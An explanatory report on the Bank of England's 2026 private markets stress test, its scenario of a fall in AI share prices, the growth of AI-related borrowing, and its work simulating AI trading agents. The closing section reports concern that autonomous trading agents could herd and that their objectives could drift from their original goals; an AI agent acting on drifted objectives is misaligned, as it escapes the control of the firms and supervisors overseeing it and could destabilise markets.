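Private equity funds buy companies with borrowed money and money from investors such as pension schemes, and try to sell them at a profit some years later. Many of these companies also borrow from private credit funds. These stakes and loans rarely change hands, so they have no daily market price and fund managers have to estimate their value.

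### Why the Bank chose private markets

When the Bank of England launched the exercise, it estimated that private equity and private credit had grown to about $11 trillion worldwide, from around $3 trillion a decade earlier. In the UK, companies backed by private equity employ just over two million people, a tenth of private sector workers, and owe up to 15% of all corporate debt. The Bank of England estimates that more than 80% of what they owe comes from private credit, high-yield bonds and leveraged loans, the markets that lend to riskier companies. The figure for UK companies in general is 30%, so companies backed by private equity would suffer much more than most if these lenders pulled back.

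Private markets have not been through a long, severe recession at their present size. Companies borrow, as do many of the funds that own or lend to them, so a bank can have money at risk at both levels. Regulators also lack the data to trace who would lose what.

The Bank cites three failures as examples of the danger: the US car parts maker First Brands, the US car lender Tricolor, and the mortgage lender Market Financial Solutions, which defaulted in February 2026. The Bank's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* attributes them largely to heavy borrowing, weak checks on borrowers and complex, opaque structures, which may also have helped conceal alleged fraud. Some UK banks lost money.

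### Five years instead of ten days

The first exercise tested whether firms could find enough cash over ten business days, while the new one tests whether UK companies could still get finance over five years.

The longer period suits private markets. Most private funds that hold UK assets give investors no right to withdraw early, so they are less exposed to a sudden rush for cash than the funds that sold gilts in 2022. Problems are more likely when loans fall due. Only about 5% of the private credit debt in the Bank's data matures by the end of 2027, but half matures by 2030, when the scenario ends, so a two-week test would have missed nearly all of those repayments.

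The participants are different too. They include 17 alternative asset managers, which run private equity and private credit funds, among them Apollo, Blackstone and KKR. These 17 firms account for about a third of recent UK private equity buyouts and half of UK private credit activity. The participants also include 11 banks, 12 institutional investors such as pension schemes and insurers, and six traditional asset managers that invest in high-yield bonds and leveraged loans.

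Firms' reactions can still make a shock worse, but more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pension scheme has 80 in listed shares and 20 in private funds. Its rules cap private funds at 25% of its assets. Listed shares fall by 35%, to 52. If the private funds have not yet lowered their valuations, they now make up 28% of the total. The scheme sells nothing but stops committing money to new funds, and a year later companies that need to refinance their loans find fewer lenders.

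The Bank wants to know how often such decisions would coincide. It is also looking for mismatched expectations, such as an owner and a lender valuing the same company differently. As in the first exercise, firms answer in two rounds.

### The scenario, year by year

The Bank of England sent firms the scenario on 19 June 2026, with about 200 variables, compared with about 40 in the first exercise. The scenario begins with worsening geopolitical tensions that break up world trade. Energy prices rise sharply, and technology companies run short of hardware components. Because the shock reduces what economies can produce, inflation rises while output falls, and central banks raise interest rates during a recession. Investors take less risk, some private funds receive more withdrawal requests than their rules allow them to meet, and managers struggle to raise new money.

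The second year is the worst. Company revenues keep falling as interest bills climb, and some large companies owned by private equity default. Lenders discover that some borrowers have fraudulently pledged the same assets twice. A large life insurer outside the exercise loses so much on private investments that people question its strength. Governments start with high debts and have little room for a big rescue package.

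Conditions stabilise in the third year, just as many companies need to refinance. By then rating agencies have downgraded the rated alternative asset managers by two notches. The recovery is slow and uneven, with growth averaging 0.7% a year from the third year to the fifth.

Press reports gave the headline figures correctly. Reuters, in the Miami Herald, had the falls in shares and output and the rise in inflation, and Alternative Credit Investor's *Bank of England reveals stress test for private markets* (2026) added an interest rate of 7%. All four match the scenario published by the Bank of England, though they do not all occur in the same year:

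| Measure | Worst point | End of year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| UK inflation | 7%, in year 1 | Close to the 2% target, or heading there |
| UK output | 4% below the start, in year 2 | 2% below |
| UK shares (FTSE All-Share index) | 35% below the start, in year 2 | 10% below |
| UK technology shares | 50% below the start, in year 2 | About 35% below |
| Bank Rate, the Bank's main interest rate | 7%, in year 2 | 4% |
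| UK unemployment | 7.5%, after year 2 | About 7% |

The share figures are annual averages, so prices on the worst days would be lower still. On that measure, shares fall further than in the past crises the Bank used for comparison, including 2008. Output falls less than it did in those crises but takes longer to recover. For a company with large debts, the slow recovery may be the harder part, because the company has to keep paying high interest while its revenue stays low.

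### Where AI comes in

Higher energy prices and scarce hardware make AI more expensive to use and slow the development of new models, which limits how much AI can raise productivity in the first year. By the third year, the expected gains from AI are arriving late, particularly in technology and services, which is one reason the recovery is slower than after past crises. Weak productivity growth also keeps inflation higher than it would otherwise be, so central banks take longer to cut interest rates. Borrowing would therefore cost more even for companies that don't use AI.

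Companies that build AI would presumably lose value, since their costs rise and their revenue comes later. The scenario's narrative gives no separate figure for them. The S&P 500 index of US shares falls by about 35% in the first year.

In the narrative, investors also worry that AI will take business from existing software and services companies. Valuations fall most at companies with what the Bank calls a "smaller moat", meaning less protection against new competitors. AI causes some of the losses, but the trade shock would produce a deep recession even without it.

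The scenario combines slower AI development with a fall in software companies' valuations, caused partly by investors' fear of AI. These effects are hard to reconcile, because slower development should give the companies more time to adapt, but both could happen if investors thought the disruption had only been postponed. The scenario leaves out a case that could be worse for software companies, in which AI improves faster than expected and they lose customers to it while the rest of the economy does well.

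It will also be hard to tell how much of any loss comes from AI. In the scenario, UK technology shares fall by 50%, but so do industrial, property and financial shares, and the Bank does not attribute those falls to AI. Technology companies' revenues, though, recover more slowly than those of industrial and property companies. The recession, high interest rates and AI will all have contributed to any heavy losses a fund reports on software. The Bank plans to test how sensitive the results are to some of its assumptions, and could in principle vary the ones about AI.

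The scenario contains no AI trading agents and no cyber attack, with or without AI. The exercise also leaves out much of the private funding for AI, because it concentrates on finance for UK companies and does not focus on venture capital, which backs start-ups, or infrastructure, which would normally include data centres. In its July report, the Bank said it expects private credit and other risky lending to play a growing part in financing AI investment. A collapse in that investment could hurt some of the same lenders, but this exercise would probably miss most of the damage.

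### What the Bank has learned about the companies

Before writing the scenario, the Bank asked the 17 alternative asset managers about their UK investments. They reported on more than 520 companies with combined revenue of over £230 billion. About 440 had private credit loans and about 130 had private equity investment, so some had both. The companies with private credit tended to be smaller. Around 60% of them earned less than £50 million a year, compared with about 30% of those with private equity.

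Their median debt was about six times annual earnings before deducting interest, tax and the falling value of assets. At that ratio, a company that earned £10 million would owe £60 million. In the second year of the scenario, the cost of borrowing through sterling high-yield bonds reaches about 18%. If the company had to replace all its debt at that rate, it would owe £10.8 million a year in interest, which is more than it earned even before the recession. Few companies would have to refinance everything at the peak, and a private lender might charge less or extend the old loan, but a typical borrower would have little spare income to cover higher interest.

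Five sectors make up over 85% of the investments by value: non-essential consumer goods and services, finance, industrial companies, information technology and healthcare. The scenario puts all but healthcare in its hardest-hit group. The Bank used the information from managers to shape the scenario, so this overlap is probably deliberate.

The funds look less fragile than the companies. About half appeared to have little or no borrowing secured on their assets. Investors have no right to withdraw from the funds that hold 96% of the UK private equity in the data. Withdrawals are a bigger concern in private credit, where funds holding just under a quarter of UK investments let investors withdraw periodically, usually every three months.

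### Lenders to software companies

A software company usually has few buildings or machines that a lender could seize and sell, so the safety of a loan depends mostly on whether the company's customers keep paying. They might stop if they can use AI to write their own software, or if a new competitor uses it to offer a similar product for much less.

A private equity fund might buy a software company for £120 million and borrow half of the price. If investors come to believe that AI will halve the company's value, the fund's £60 million stake is worthless, and any further fall leaves the company worth less than its debt. The company may still be paying interest on time, but it will probably struggle to refinance when the loan matures, because a new lender is unlikely to lend £60 million against a business worth no more than that. The original lender then has to extend the loan, accept a loss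 or take over the company. Lenders do not share in the profits when a company does well, so they have no matching gains to offset such losses.

Before the scenario came out, investors were already worried about loans to companies that AI could disrupt. The Bank of England's *FPC summary and record April 2026* (2026) reports that this worry had helped weaken confidence in private credit even before war broke out in the Middle East. In July the Bank said lending in risky credit markets was significantly concentrated in sectors such as software. It said the prices of some listed private credit funds and of loans to software companies already reflected the concerns.

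Some investors tried to withdraw their money. City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up 'shadow banking' stress test* (2026) reports that BlackRock, Blackstone and Blue Owl restricted withdrawals from large US private credit funds, and that the share prices of Blackstone and Blue Owl had fallen by about 40% since the start of the year. Such funds typically cap withdrawals at 5% of the fund each quarter. The cap protects a fund from having to sell loans in a hurry, but it also gives investors a reason to ask for their money before others do.

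The rating agency Fitch put the private credit default rate at a record 6%, but the rate among software companies at only 1.2%, the lowest of any sector, according to a summary by debtserious in *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*. Industrial companies had the highest rate, at 10.4%. These figures are good evidence that AI had not yet stopped many software companies from paying their debts, but much weaker evidence about whether those companies will be able to refinance in 2029, which is what worries lenders.

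Losses on software loans could also affect companies in other industries. A private credit fund that has lost money may lend less to all borrowers, and its bank may cut the fund's credit line. After the recent defaults, some banks were already examining their lending to private markets more closely. The Bank noted that this could be prudent but could also make credit harder to get. Individual lenders cannot easily judge how far a reduction in credit would spread, so the exercise should be useful here even though its AI element is small.

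### The industry's response

The Alternative Credit Council, the private credit arm of AIMA, has supported the exercise from the start. The Council said in *ACC backs Bank of England's new private markets stress test* (2025) that it had helped with the design. When the scenario came out, the Council called it "deliberately very severe" and said the exercise posed conceptual and practical challenges. It hoped data would replace what AIMA's *Bank of England publishes scenario for private markets stress test* (2026) calls "generalised, anxiety-inducing speculation" about private credit.

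The Council represents the lenders being examined, and calling the scenario extreme gives them an explanation if the results look bad. But the scenario is only about as severe as the Bank's test for large banks. Firms helped design the exercise, so they could have steered the Bank away from awkward subjects. The Bank had little choice but to involve them, because it needed volunteers and they held most of the data. The finished scenario includes fraud, failed fundraising and downgrades of the managers, so the firms do not seem to have talked the Bank out of much.

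Private equity and private credit managers often say that they can invest when others are selling. To guard against optimistic answers, the Bank will also ask participants when they would do this and whether they would need to raise money first. A manager that plans to buy loans at low prices with a fund it has not yet raised may find that pension schemes have stopped committing money.

Taking part is a lot of work. *Private credit firms draft in City advisers* (Lyon, 2026) reported in June that the Bank had let participants bring in outside advisers. That should help firms that have never done a stress test, though an adviser's model may not reflect what a fund's managers would do under pressure.

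### The timetable

The exercise has run later than planned. In an early guide for its members, the Alternative Credit Council expected the scenario in the first quarter of 2026 and initial findings in the third. The scenario came out near the end of the second quarter, and the Bank then promised first-round findings "later in 2026". It had planned to publish the final report in early 2027 and now expects to do so in the first half of that year.

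Some people wanted the Bank to move faster as private credit funds came under strain. In March 2026 Bailey explained the pace to a House of Lords committee. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* says the Bank would move as quickly as practicable but had to limit the burden on firms.

The delay matters more for software than for most sectors because the company data in the July report are from the second half of 2025, before much of the 2026 sell-off in software and before Anthropic revealed Mythos. The report describes what the companies owed and who had financed them, but not how firms would respond to the scenario. The exercise was still under way on 21 October, according to Claims Journal. The Bank planned to share the first-round results by the end of 2026 and run the second round early in 2027.

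## The Bank's scenario of a fall in AI share prices, July 2026

In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England published staff estimates of what would happen to the UK if investors lost confidence in AI's future profits. This desk-based exercise, which Bailey mentioned to MPs the same month, was smaller than the private markets scenario and treated AI as the only cause of trouble rather than one of several.

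In the scenario, US shares fall by 45% over six quarters and UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. The Bank concluded that UK banks had already come through harsher tests. That conclusion is fairly sound for banks, but the analysis assumes that government bond markets work normally throughout.

### Why AI shares could fall so far

The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, makes up around half the value of the world's listed shares. By the Bank's count, AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500 in June 2026, up from about a quarter in 2022. So these companies accounted for roughly a quarter of the world's share value, before counting AI companies listed in Asia, such as Samsung.

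The shares were also expensive. One measure the Bank follows is US companies' average earnings over ten years as a percentage of their share prices, minus the return on government bonds. A lower figure means investors earn less for taking the extra risk of owning shares. By June it was approaching levels last seen in the dotcom bubble of the late 1990s. Even without the 30 US companies most affected by AI, it was around its lowest since 2007, so AI doesn't explain all of the high prices.

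High AI share prices make sense if profits grow fast enough. That requires companies to build the data centres despite possible shortages of chips and electricity, customers to adopt AI and pay for it, and lenders to keep lending. Spending by the five hyperscalers (Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) is also revenue for chipmakers and data centre builders, so a setback at a few companies could lower expected earnings at many others.

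Circular financing makes those earnings harder to judge. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, and the developer gains computing power that helps it attract more investors. Both companies look more valuable, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. The developer does have usable chips, and the arrangement works out well if customers come later, but if they don't, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment.

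### The turn from cash to debt

The Bank became more worried as AI companies began to borrow, because a lender that is not repaid takes a loss and may stop lending to others. A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but it does not mean that anyone has missed a payment.

The Bank says that in 2025 AI companies' planned investment outgrew the cash they generated. Analysts' forecasts of how much the hyperscalers would invest in 2028 rose from less than $600 billion in December 2025 to over $1 trillion by July 2026. At the end of 2025 the hyperscalers owed only 3% of outstanding investment-grade (relatively safe) US corporate debt, but they issued more than 15% of the new debt in the first few months of 2026.

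Some of the borrowing does not appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. A separate company, set up for the purpose, borrows to build a data centre, and the hyperscaler promises to rent it for years or to cover some of the lenders' losses. If AI revenue disappoints, the hyperscaler still owes the rent, but the lenders bear the loss if its promise turns out to be weaker than they thought.

Much of the debt runs for more than ten years and has funded data centre buildings rather than the chips inside them. A building that cannot house the newest chips may still lose value long before its owner has repaid the loan. The evidence on how long chips hold their value is mixed. Shortages have kept older ones in demand, but rapid innovation could make them obsolete sooner.

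### How the Bank's warnings changed

At first the Bank's warnings were mostly about share prices. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that shares looked expensive on several measures. That December, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*, the Bank described UK share prices as close to their most stretched since 2008 and compared US prices with those before the dotcom crash. But it also planned to lower the capital that banks must hold, after stress tests showed that they could withstand a crisis.

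The FPC also warned in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) that damage to the world economy from war in the Middle East made it more likely that several weaknesses would cause trouble at the same time. By July it was concerned about the speed of AI borrowing and about hedge funds buying shares with borrowed money as well.

In its November report, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It argued that this financing linked different parts of the financial system, making trouble in one more likely to spread to another. By then, who had lent to AI companies mattered at least as much as whether their shares were too expensive.

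Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's newest estimates. The hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, around 8% of all bonds sold by investment-grade companies. Together with chipmakers and data centre operators, they are borrowing more than the UK government.

Other totals are larger because they count more borrowers or more kinds of debt, as EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains. The largest includes promises as well as debt:

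| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, for all of 2026 | Over $305 billion | Bonds sold by hyperscalers |
| Bank of England, to early September 2026 | About $450 billion | AI-related debt issued worldwide |
| Market estimate for 2026 | $599 billion | AI-related debt |
| US Federal Reserve, by October 2026 | Over $680 billion | Debt tied to advanced computing, including some private deals |
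| Bank of England, November 2026 | Just over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' existing debt and their other commitments |

The other commitments include leases, agreements to buy equipment, guarantees and backup loans, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Faisal (2026) points out in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the $4 trillion is not a forecast of losses. Faisal also lists SpaceX as a sixth hyperscaler, so the November figures may cover a slightly larger group than the July figures.

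In November, the Federal Reserve found that the largest US banks also had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, utilities and others involved in financing AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

### Bailey on overestimated returns

Bailey warned in September 2026 that concentrated and intertwined AI investments could lead to a correction, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*. He gave a fuller account in a lecture at the University of Zurich on 9 November.

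EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Bailey described several ways the boom could go wrong even if the technology works. Investors might overestimate the returns from a useful product, or expect them too soon, as has happened with earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy. He also repeated his point from the BBC interview about investors pricing every company as a winner. The public could also lose trust in AI, which would hurt the value of AI companies until the causes of the distrust were dealt with.

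A delay would hurt lenders differently from shareholders. If investors discount future profits at 8% a year, a delay of three years makes those profits worth about a fifth less today. Shareholders can absorb that loss. But a company that had counted on the profits to pay interest has to find another source for three years of payments, and it may have to borrow again just when lenders have become nervous.

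Bailey did not say there was a bubble, explaining that "bubble spotting is an imprecise science." He remained optimistic that AI and robotics could help economies grow faster, and he thought AI investment was already helping the UK economy hold up better than expected. He gave business services as an example but no estimate of the effect, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026).

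### The scenario and its result

The shock begins in the US, where investors decide that AI will do less for productivity and profits than they had thought. Share prices fall by 45% over a year and a half. Corporate credit spreads widen by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens for a long time.

AI companies could not cause a 45% fall in the S&P 500 by themselves unless they lost nearly all their value. They make up about half of the index's value, so a 70% fall in their shares would lower it by 35%. For the index to fall 45%, the other companies would also have to lose 20% on average. The scenario therefore describes a general crash that begins with AI. Falls this severe have happened before, as when the S&P 500 lost almost half its value between 2000 and 2002.

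The Bank of England attributes about 36% of the effect on UK output to share prices and about 50% to credit spreads. That gives the following split of the 2.2 percentage points:

| Cause | Share of the effect | Loss of UK output, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Wider credit spreads | About 50% | 1.1 |
| Lower share prices | About 36% | 0.8 |
| Everything else | About 14% | 0.3 |

The UK economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, so the total loss would peak at about £66 billion a year. The Bank does not explain the last row, but the most likely causes are weaker demand from abroad and the fall in the dollar.

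Higher borrowing costs do more of the damage than lower share prices, so the result depends heavily on how far credit spreads widen. If spreads widened half as much and their effect shrank in proportion, output would fall by about 1.65 points instead of 2.2. The scenario's 3.5-point increase in spreads is large, well over twice the rise for safer sterling corporate bonds in the first system-wide exercise. But the July report doesn't specify which kinds of company the increase applies to, and spreads for risky borrowers normally move much more than spreads for safe ones.

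### How a fall in US shares reaches a British company

UK share indices contain few AI companies, but this gives the country only limited protection from a fall in AI share prices, because frightened investors tend to pull out of risky assets everywhere.

For example, a British manufacturer that owns no US shares might have to replace £50 million of bonds next year. It expected to pay 6% interest, or £3 million a year, based on 4.5% for a safe government bond plus a credit spread of 1.5 points. If its spread widens by 3.5 points, it has to pay 9.5%, or £4.75 million a year. It might postpone a new production line to save money, in which case its suppliers would lose orders and some of their workers would lose overtime or jobs. Interest rates on government bonds might fall at the same time, especially if the Bank cut its own rate, and that would offset part of the increase.

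With share prices lower, the manufacturer would also raise less money by selling new shares, and some of its customers would spend less because their savings had shrunk. The weaker dollar would cut its income from exports. A $13 million US order brings in £10 million when a pound costs $1.30, but only about £9 million when it costs $1.45.

### Whether earlier bank tests cover the shock

The Bank concluded that its 2025 bank capital stress test and its 2024 desk-based analysis had already covered economic effects of this size:

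| | AI scenario, July 2026 | Bank capital stress test, 2025 | Desk-based analysis, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Investors lose confidence in AI profits | A worldwide supply shock that raises inflation | Two versions, one a supply shock and one a slump in demand |
| UK output | 2.2 percentage points lower | Falls by 5% | Falls into a severe recession in both |
| Bank Rate | No figure given | Rises to 8% | Rises sharply in one and falls close to zero in the other |
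| What staff or banks worked out | The effect on the economy | The effect on each bank's capital | The effect on the banking system |

For ordinary lending, the Bank's conclusion is convincing. Banks lose money on loans mainly when people lose their jobs, companies fail and property prices fall. In the 2025 test, unemployment rose to 8.5%, house prices fell by 28% and output fell more than twice as much as in the AI scenario. An AI crash would probably be closer to the slump in demand that the Bank tested in 2024, since it would tend to lower inflation, and the banks withstood that too. The 2025 test also covered trading losses and lending to private market funds, according to the contents of the Bank's December 2025 report.

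But similar falls in output can come with very different losses for banks. A crash that starts with AI would cause the largest losses at banks that lend to technology companies or hedge funds, and a bank with few bad mortgages could still do badly. The 2025 test also took place before most of the AI borrowing of 2026. The Bank's claim was about effects on the economy, so it doesn't show that the older tests covered every move in financial markets.

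Those tests say even less about non-banks, such as the LDI funds at the centre of the 2022 crisis.

### Government bonds and the missing stress

The Bank thought a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly, but it was less confident about what might follow. In its analysis, governments' debts rose relative to the size of their economies, but the markets for gilts and US government bonds kept working well. The Bank acknowledged that the effects could have been worse if those markets had come under pressure.

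Investors count on AI to raise economic growth, which would make government debts easier to bear. If a country's debt equals its annual output, each percentage point of lower annual growth adds about one percentage point a year to the ratio of debt to output, or roughly ten points over a decade. A loss of confidence in AI could therefore lead investors to demand higher interest from governments that already owe a lot. By November 2026, government bond yields in several rich countries were near their highest for two decades.

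A crash could also push interest rates down. Building data centres uses a great deal of capital, which the Bank thinks may be raising interest rates around the world. If companies stopped building, that pressure would ease. Frightened investors also often buy government bonds, which lowers yields, although they sold them in the dash for cash of 2020. Nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger, and the July analysis doesn't explore the bad case, in which rates rise.

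Hedge funds are the most direct link between AI shares and gilts. By July 2026 their borrowing from banks to trade shares had risen by around 40% in a year to a record, and many had concentrated on the same sectors, such as chipmaking. Some also hold government bonds bought with borrowed money.

Suppose a fund has capital of 100 and has borrowed 700, and holds AI shares worth 200 and gilts worth 600. Its assets are eight times its capital, the most its lenders allow. If the shares fall by 20%, the fund loses 40, which leaves it with capital of 60 and assets of 760. To get back to eight times its capital, it has to cut its assets to 480 by selling 280. It might sell mostly gilts, because they are easier to sell quickly than falling shares. In this example, a loss of 40 on AI shares leads to as much as 280 of gilt sales, even though nothing had gone wrong in the gilt market. Other funds in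 the same position would be selling too.

Funds that promise investors a multiple of the market's daily return would make the fall in share prices worse. In the US they hold about $200 billion. If all of them promised twice the daily return and the shares they track fell 10%, they would have to sell about $40 billion of shares by the end of the day to maintain that multiple, whether or not their managers thought the price was fair.

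These links were mildly tested in the autumn of 2026. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November, according to Morningstar, before prices partly recovered. Hedge funds cutting their borrowing had made recent market moves larger, but the effect on other markets was limited. Separately, the Bank of England noted that sales by hedge funds had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, with little effect on gilts. The funds' net borrowing in the gilt repo market had also fallen somewhat since July. These are good signs, though share prices fell much less than in the scenario.

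### Jobs

The July work also leaves out AI's effects on the labour market, which the Bank plans to study later. The omission matters because unemployment is one of the main reasons people fail to repay mortgages and credit cards.

A crash caused by AI performing worse than expected might come with fewer job losses from automation. A harder case would arise if AI worked well but earned little for the companies that make it, perhaps because competition drove down its price. Employers could then replace workers cheaply while AI shares fell, so banks might face bad loans from both technology companies and households. A scenario that covers only falling markets would miss this combination. Bailey's point that investors could overestimate the returns from a useful technology makes it more than a theoretical possibility.

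### What other authorities expect

The European Central Bank (ECB) shares most of the Bank's concerns. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, says AI share prices depend on very ambitious earnings forecasts and that circular financing makes real demand hard to measure. Earnings could fall short of those forecasts if competitors offer cheaper AI models, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

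The ECB thinks euro area banks' own exposure to an AI correction is small but, like the Bank of England, sees their links with non-banks as the weak point through which they could suffer. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports that the ECB also sees a risk specific to Europe, because technology companies have been selling bonds in euros to pay for data centres, which gives European investors a direct stake.

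Both central banks compare the boom with the dotcom years. The ECB thinks a wave of large share sales could be a sign that the boom is nearing its end, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). The Federal Reserve prefers a comparison with the telecoms companies that built broadband networks around 2000, EconoTimes reports. That comparison seems closer, because those companies also spent heavily on equipment before they had the customers to pay for it.

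In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate correction in AI shares, combined with tighter financial conditions, would reduce global growth that year by about 0.4 percentage points. The Bank's figure for the UK, 2.2 points, is much larger mainly because its scenario involves a bigger shock. The Fund assumed a milder correction than the dotcom crash, while the Bank's scenario is nearly as severe as that crash.

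### The case that the prices are right

The dotcom comparison has limits. Most hyperscalers have high credit ratings and modest debts relative to their size, and the Bank acknowledges that share prices rose in the first half of 2026 partly because of good earnings. Measures based on ten years of past earnings make any fast-growing company look expensive. Doubts about whether AI can do useful work have also weakened. The Bank's July report cites an estimate by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, that the best models had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take an expert 16 hours.

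Anthropic's share sale on 19 November 2026 provided newer evidence. The company sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, and the price rose 17% on the first day, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. AI stocks swung sharply that month, so investors were not simply following a rising market. The price fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December it was about 45% above the $83 sale price, according to Fortune.

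Anthropic also has real customers. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Few companies in the dotcom bubble had anything comparable. But quarter-on-quarter revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

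Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation was about 26 times that annual rate of revenue. If we assume that a mature technology company is worth five times its revenue, Anthropic would need about $350 billion of annual revenue to justify the price. It would get there in just over a year if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, but would need more than four years at 10% a quarter. Investors can reasonably expect either growth rate, and a shift from the higher to the lower could cause a very sharp fall in the shares even if nothing went wrong with the technology.

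## Testing how AI trading agents behave, April to November 2026

Herding by AI agents is harder to test than a fall in AI share prices, because few financial firms yet let agents trade on their own. So the Bank has joined other central banks in building a simulated market in which AI models manage the money. Breeden described this work to MPs in April 2026. Academic researchers have also run experiments, with conflicting results on whether AI would herd more than people do.

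### How much firms leave to agents

Plenty of automated trading doesn't involve an AI agent. A person might program conventional software to sell 1% of a holding every ten minutes. An agent could read the news, decide the holding was too risky, choose how to sell it and pick something else to buy.

Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. She gave the speech, *Agents of change*, on 30 June at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra.

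Newer figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey it has run with the FCA. The survey drew answers from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, mainly to help people make decisions:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
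|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within rules set in advance | 46% |
| Act, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments, or expected to within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story.

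These percentages count every firm equally, regardless of how much it trades. Many respondents are insurers and other businesses that would have little use for a trading agent, so the market could change a great deal if three or four of the largest traders changed their policy. For now, the largest traders seem to be among the more cautious.

The 80% figure may matter more than the 2%. If analysts at many funds ask similar AI models whether to sell, and usually take the advice, the funds will tend to sell together even if a person approves every trade. Herding could therefore begin before autonomous trading does, and a regulator that counted only autonomous agents would miss it.

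Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024, although the two surveys had different respondents. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own safety assurances, 凤凰网 reports.

### Why a little agreement matters a lot

Suppose 100 funds each buy or sell one unit of the same share, and each is as likely to buy as to sell. If the funds decide independently, most of the orders cancel out, and the difference between purchases and sales, called the net order, is typically about 10 units. If the correlation between any two funds' decisions is 0.5, the net order is typically about 71 units.

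The general formula is:

typical net order = √(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

Here N is the number of funds and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. "Typical" means one standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results spread around their average. Each fund adds 1 to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and its correlation with the N − 1 others adds (N − 1)ρ, so the total is N + N(N − 1)ρ. With 100 funds and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 5,050 and the standard deviation is about 71.

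A correlation of 0.5 means that two funds make the same choice 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Much weaker agreement is enough to cause trouble:

| Correlation | How often two funds agree | Typical net order, 100 funds | Typical net order, 10,000 funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 24 | About 2,240 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 71 | About 7,070 |
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 10,000 |

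When funds trade independently, the market becomes calmer as more of them join. A hundred times as many funds produce a net order only ten times as large, so the net order falls from 10% of all trading to 1%. If the correlation between funds is just 0.05, the net order stays above 20% of trading however many funds join. Any two of these funds would agree 52.5% of the time, which a supervisor comparing them would hardly notice.

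The size of the net order matters because somebody has to take the other side. If dealers in the 100-fund market can absorb 30 units a day before prices move sharply, and net orders follow a bell curve, independent funds would exceed that limit on about three days in a thousand. Funds with a correlation of 0.05 would exceed it on about one day in five, and those with a correlation of 0.5 on two days in three.

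The formula describes a single round of trading and leaves out the spiral in which falling prices force more sales. It also treats the correlation as fixed, although funds that act independently in quiet markets may act alike in a crisis. Some correlated sales are justified. If a company has lost its main customer, investors ought to sell its shares, and selling quickly makes prices more accurate. Correlated selling is dangerous when funds share an error, or when they must all sell at once whatever they think the shares are worth.

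### Where the correlation could come from

Shared models are the most obvious cause. If 100 funds were split evenly among three AI models, and funds with the same model always traded alike, their net order would typically be about 58, compared with about 10 if every fund decided independently. If only 20 funds shared a model and the other 80 decided independently, the typical net order would still be about 22. In practice, funds would give the same model different instructions and data, which would weaken the effect, but nobody has measured by how much in a real market.

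Using a different model from everyone else may not help much if all the models were trained on similar text or receive the same news. A false AI-generated report of a bank failure could mislead several models in the same minute. Human traders can fall for false news too, but they usually take longer to act on it, which leaves time to check the report with the bank.

AI agents with similar objectives can herd even when their models and data differ. If every fund tells its agent to sell risky assets once prices become volatile enough, the agents may all sell on the same afternoon, even if they value each share differently. Their sales make prices more volatile, which triggers selling by agents with slightly higher limits. Breeden is especially concerned about objectives that drift from the original goals, an example of what AI researchers call misalignment.

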